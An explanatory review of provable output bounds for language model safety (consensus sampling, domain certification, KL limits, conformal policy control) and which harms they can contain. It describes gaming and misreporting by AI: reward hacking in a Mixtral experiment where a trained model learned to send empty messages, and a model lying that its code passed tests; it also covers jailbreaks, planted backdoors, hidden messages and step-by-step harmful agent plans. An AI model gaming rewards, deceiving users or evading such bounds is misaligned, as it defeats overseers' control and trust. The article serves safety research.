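In a talk with the same title, Kalai (2025) concedes that the guarantee is useful only when a good model is extremely unlikely to cause the harm. If users can jailbreak today's models (trick them into ignoring their safety training) about 5% of the time, a bound of ten times that rate is "not very useful". Some jailbreaks also work on many models. The guarantee is better suited to backdoors, which make a model misbehave when it sees a secret trigger, because an attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in more than k − s models. Kalai has no answer to how developers would get the good models.

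### A version that never abstains

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (Cui, Fu and colleagues, 2026; first released December 2025) proposes reliable consensus sampling, which runs the same R attempts but stores the rejected outputs. If every attempt fails, it takes the s rejected outputs that were most likely to be accepted, or all R if R is smaller than s. It scores each one by adding up the k − s highest probabilities that the models give it, and returns the output with the highest score.

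The risk is then at most

R · μ + (1 − Z)^R · ρ

where μ is the safe models' average risk, Z is the chance that one attempt succeeds, and ρ is the chance that the fallback returns something harmful. Cui and colleagues treat the second term as negligible. This is reasonable when Z is large, but with Z = 0.001 and R = 10, the fallback handles 99% of requests, and the bound is hardly better than ρ.

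The fallback can also favour a malicious model. Suppose there are three models, s = 2 and R = 2, and two outputs have been rejected. One is planted and has probabilities 1, 0 and 0 under the three models. The other is ordinary and has probabilities 0.001, 0.001 and 0. The rule compares each output's highest probability, so it returns the planted one, whereas the original method would have abstained.

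In simulations built from the output probabilities of small Qwen models, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* reports a "safe rate" of 77.4% for its new method, compared with 12.6% for the original. This rate is the share of requests answered by a safe model, so abstaining lowers it, and the original method abstained 75.8% of the time. An unsafe model answered 22.6% of requests with the new method and 11.7% with the original, so the new method is more useful but, by this measure, less safe.

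### Keeping a chatbot on one subject

Domain certification has a narrower aim. A health service may want its chatbot to answer medical questions but not to help with tax fraud, whatever the prompt. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) uses a small guide model trained only on text about the permitted subject. Its algorithm, VALID, adapts CP-k. Given a prompt x, VALID draws an answer y of N tokens from the large model L and returns it if log₂(L(y|x)/G(y)) is at most k·N, where G(y) is the probability that the guide gives the same answer without seeing the prompt. After T rejections, it refuses.

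For every possible prompt, the probability of returning y is at most

2^(kN) · T · G(y)

The prompt does not appear in this bound, so a jailbreak cannot raise it. In near access-freeness, the safe model is conditioned on the prompt, so pasting in a protected page defeats that guarantee. Leaving the prompt out requires a much larger k, because the guide's predictions cannot depend on the question. Suppose k is 5 bits per token, T is 1 and the guide gives off-topic text a surprisal of 8 bits per token. A particular 50-token off-topic answer then has a probability of at most 2⁻¹⁵⁰. The bound would not limit on-topic text with a surprisal of 4 bits per token.

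The guides had between 34 million and 184 million parameters, far fewer than the models they restricted. With k set so that the system wrongly rejected 10% of on-topic samples, 95% of off-topic samples had a certified probability below 10⁻¹⁰. The loss of utility was clearest on PubMedQA, a test of medical questions. An answer counted only if the large model was right and VALID would have accepted the correct explanation. The score fell from 73.4% without a certificate to 66.7% when every off-topic test sample had a bound of 10⁻⁵, and to 47.7% at 10⁻¹⁰.

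These bounds apply to each off-topic answer separately. There are too many possible answers to add the bounds up, so Emde and colleagues certify only the worst case in a finite test set. The total chance of an off-topic answer has no proven limit.

The guide also captures little of what text means. A guide for tax advice would accept "once a year" as an answer to how often a tax report is due, which is reasonable, but also to how often to shower. It may also fail to distinguish a correct medical statement from its opposite. Emde and colleagues say that the method probably cannot align a model, as opposed to "shushing" it.

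### Why a KL limit may not contain a reward-seeking model

Developers already keep models near a reference during reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn a higher reward, such as a better rating from a scoring program. The reward never captures exactly what people want, so developers commonly add a penalty for KL divergence from the model as it was before reinforcement learning. That base model learned to imitate human writing, so developers hope that staying near it rules out behaviour no person would choose.

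In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Michael Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that this hope is misplaced. (Michael Cohen is not the Cohen who proposed the clean-room guarantee.) A model can be close to an imitation of trusted people without being close to the people themselves. Suppose the people never take a certain action, but the imitator's uncertainty leads it to give that action a probability of one in a thousand. The people's KL divergence from the imitator is only 0.001 nats. A trained model that matches the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the people, because the model sometimes takes the action they never take.

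Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable explanation of the behaviour it has seen and gives simpler ones more weight. The argument runs as follows:

1. When something unprecedented happens, past data cannot show how the trusted people would react.
2. The imitator must therefore give some probability to every possible change in their behaviour. A change that takes n bits to describe gets a share of roughly 2⁻ⁿ.
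3. "From now on, maximize the reward" takes few bits to describe.
4. A trained model can therefore switch to that behaviour for a single payment of about n bits, then continue at almost no further cost.

More training data hardly helps. It makes unprecedented events more complicated to describe, but the complexity of the simplest one grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

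To test part of this, Michael Cohen and colleagues used the language model Mixtral as both a teacher and a student. They trained the teacher to get replies with positive sentiment, with a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats per 256-token conversation. The teacher learned to send empty messages. The student then sent empty replies, which the scoring program rated as neutral, giving the teacher a safe, middling reward. With 20 nats, most of the KL divergence came in the first few turns, and staying silent after that added almost none. Another language model, used to judge which teacher was better, chose the untrained one over the 10-nat version 85% of the time and over the 20-nat version 89% of the time.

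A budget of 20 nats over 256 tokens is less than 0.08 nats per token. Anchored Decoding still had a meaningful bound on copying at 1.5 nats per token, because reproducing a 200-token passage takes hundreds of nats, while silence takes only ten or twenty. Bounding max divergence would not solve this, since 10 nats allow a behaviour to become 22,000 times as likely, which is enough to make a rare behaviour constant.

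Michael Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that no real system is an ideal imitator and that the experiment did not show that reward-maximizing behaviour is generally simple. Still, a trained model in the experiment found a simple and undesirable behaviour within a tight budget.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) makes a related case against KL penalties when reward errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few outputs are overrated by enormous amounts. Raising an output's probability from one in a billion to 1% adds only about 0.15 nats to the KL divergence. If that output is overrated by enough, the change raises the average reward more than any real improvement would.

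Michael Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious reference. It gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the trusted person assigns to it, and asks a human for help with the remaining probability. If one of these models is correct, a system near this reference is at least as near to the trusted person. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version.

The limit can also be set by measuring harm. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) caps how much more likely each action can become than under a safe policy. The method starts with a strict cap and loosens it as long as the estimated risk is acceptable, using data from the safe policy reweighted to reflect the new behaviour. This replaces an arbitrary k with a risk tolerance that a user can understand. The guarantee holds on average over situations, and only if the mix of situations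 stays the same, so it would not cover the unprecedented events in Michael Cohen's theorem.

In one test, a model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences in a simulated design problem. Without the cap, more than 80% of its proposals soon broke the rules. The cap kept violations near the chosen level, and when that level was above 60%, the model performed slightly better with the cap than without it. Such a high tolerance makes sense when a failure only wastes an experiment, but not when it causes serious harm.

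### Which harms resemble copying

Output bounds are well suited to preventing a model from copying long passages of a novel, for four reasons. Leaving the novel out of the training data produces a safe reference model, the passage is long and improbable under that model, a single output contains the harm, and the reference model is useful enough that staying close to it is acceptable. Other harms meet these conditions less well.

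| Harm | Can leaving data out make a safe reference? | Is the bad output long and improbable? | Is the harm in one output? | Is the reference useful enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying long passages | yes, if every copy is removed | yes | mostly | yes, with a large budget |
| Dangerous instructions | largely | whole procedures, but not single details | not always | yes, for unrelated tasks |
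| Deception | no | often not | sometimes | unclear |
| Harm during long agent tasks | no known way | not reliably | often not | probably not |

Among alignment problems beyond copying, dangerous instructions come closest to having the safe model that an output bound needs. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters after removing the 8–9% of documents that contained terms linked to biological threats. The models knew little about the subject and performed as well as before on unrelated tasks. They still resisted relearning it after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood. A developer could in principle use such a model as the safe model in Anchored Decoding and a stronger one as the risky model.

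The case for output bounds is weaker for dangerous knowledge than for copying. Copyright protects wording, but a dangerous procedure is equally dangerous in any wording, so the bound has to cover every paraphrase. It may still work for a whole procedure. If there are 30 choices and an uninformed model gets each right one time in four, the procedure holds 60 bits, and a 20-bit budget leaves at most a 2⁻⁴⁰ chance that the model outputs all of it correctly. The same budget does not protect a single missing detail worth 10 bits. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) argues that a user can rebuild forbidden knowledge from answers that are each permissible, and that any proper defence will make the model less useful to honest users. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could also use dangerous information in the prompt, so such a model is not a safe reference for a chatbot that can search the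 web.

For deception, leaving data out does not give a safe reference. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) removed most discussion of AI from the training data of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. Given a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action in scenarios about deception, power-seeking and similar risks, the model chose the misaligned action 31% of the time, down from 45%. A budget of 2 bits allows that rate to quadruple, which puts the bound above 100%, so it rules out nothing. Adding invented documents about well-behaved AI systems lowered the rate to 9%, but a budget of 4 bits still puts the bound above 100%. These were multiple-choice questions, so the rates are not estimates of how often a chatbot would deceive anyone.

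Lies are also often short. If a user asks an AI system whether its code passed the tests, "yes" could be a lie, but an honest reference model that does not know the result may also say "yes" half the time. Hidden messages are an exception because they can be long, and an honest model would almost never produce a particular one by chance. This is why Kalai and colleagues chose them. However, their method needs safe models to overlap and harmful answers to be unlikely by chance, and these requirements conflict because longer answers make a specific harm less likely but also reduce the overlap.

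Output bounds are least suited to long agent tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) warns that each step can look acceptable while the whole sequence leads to an outcome nobody would approve. A developer could treat the entire task as one output with a single bound, but the log-ratios of the individual actions add up. An agent that diverges from the reference by 0.1 bits on each of 1,000 actions reaches a total of 100 bits, enough to permit a harmful plan that the reference would follow with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Limiting the total to 20 bits would leave an average of 0.02 bits per action, and the agent could hardly improve on the reference.

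It is also unclear what data a developer would leave out to make an agent safe. A harmful plan may consist of reading files, running commands and sending messages, all of which a useful agent has to do. People also want advanced agents for the tasks that a weaker reference cannot do. Michael Cohen and colleagues accept that even their cautious reference could limit what a superhuman system achieves, and they aim for "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman" performance.

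Supporters can reply that a bound does not have to cover every harm to be useful. Inspection cannot reliably find a well-hidden message, and ordinary guardrails offer no guarantee against the next jailbreak, whereas consensus sampling and domain certification each come with proven guarantees about these problems. So far, though, the evidence comes from small tests, in which the largest models had seven or eight billion parameters. No developer appears to have announced using either method in a major product by December 2026.
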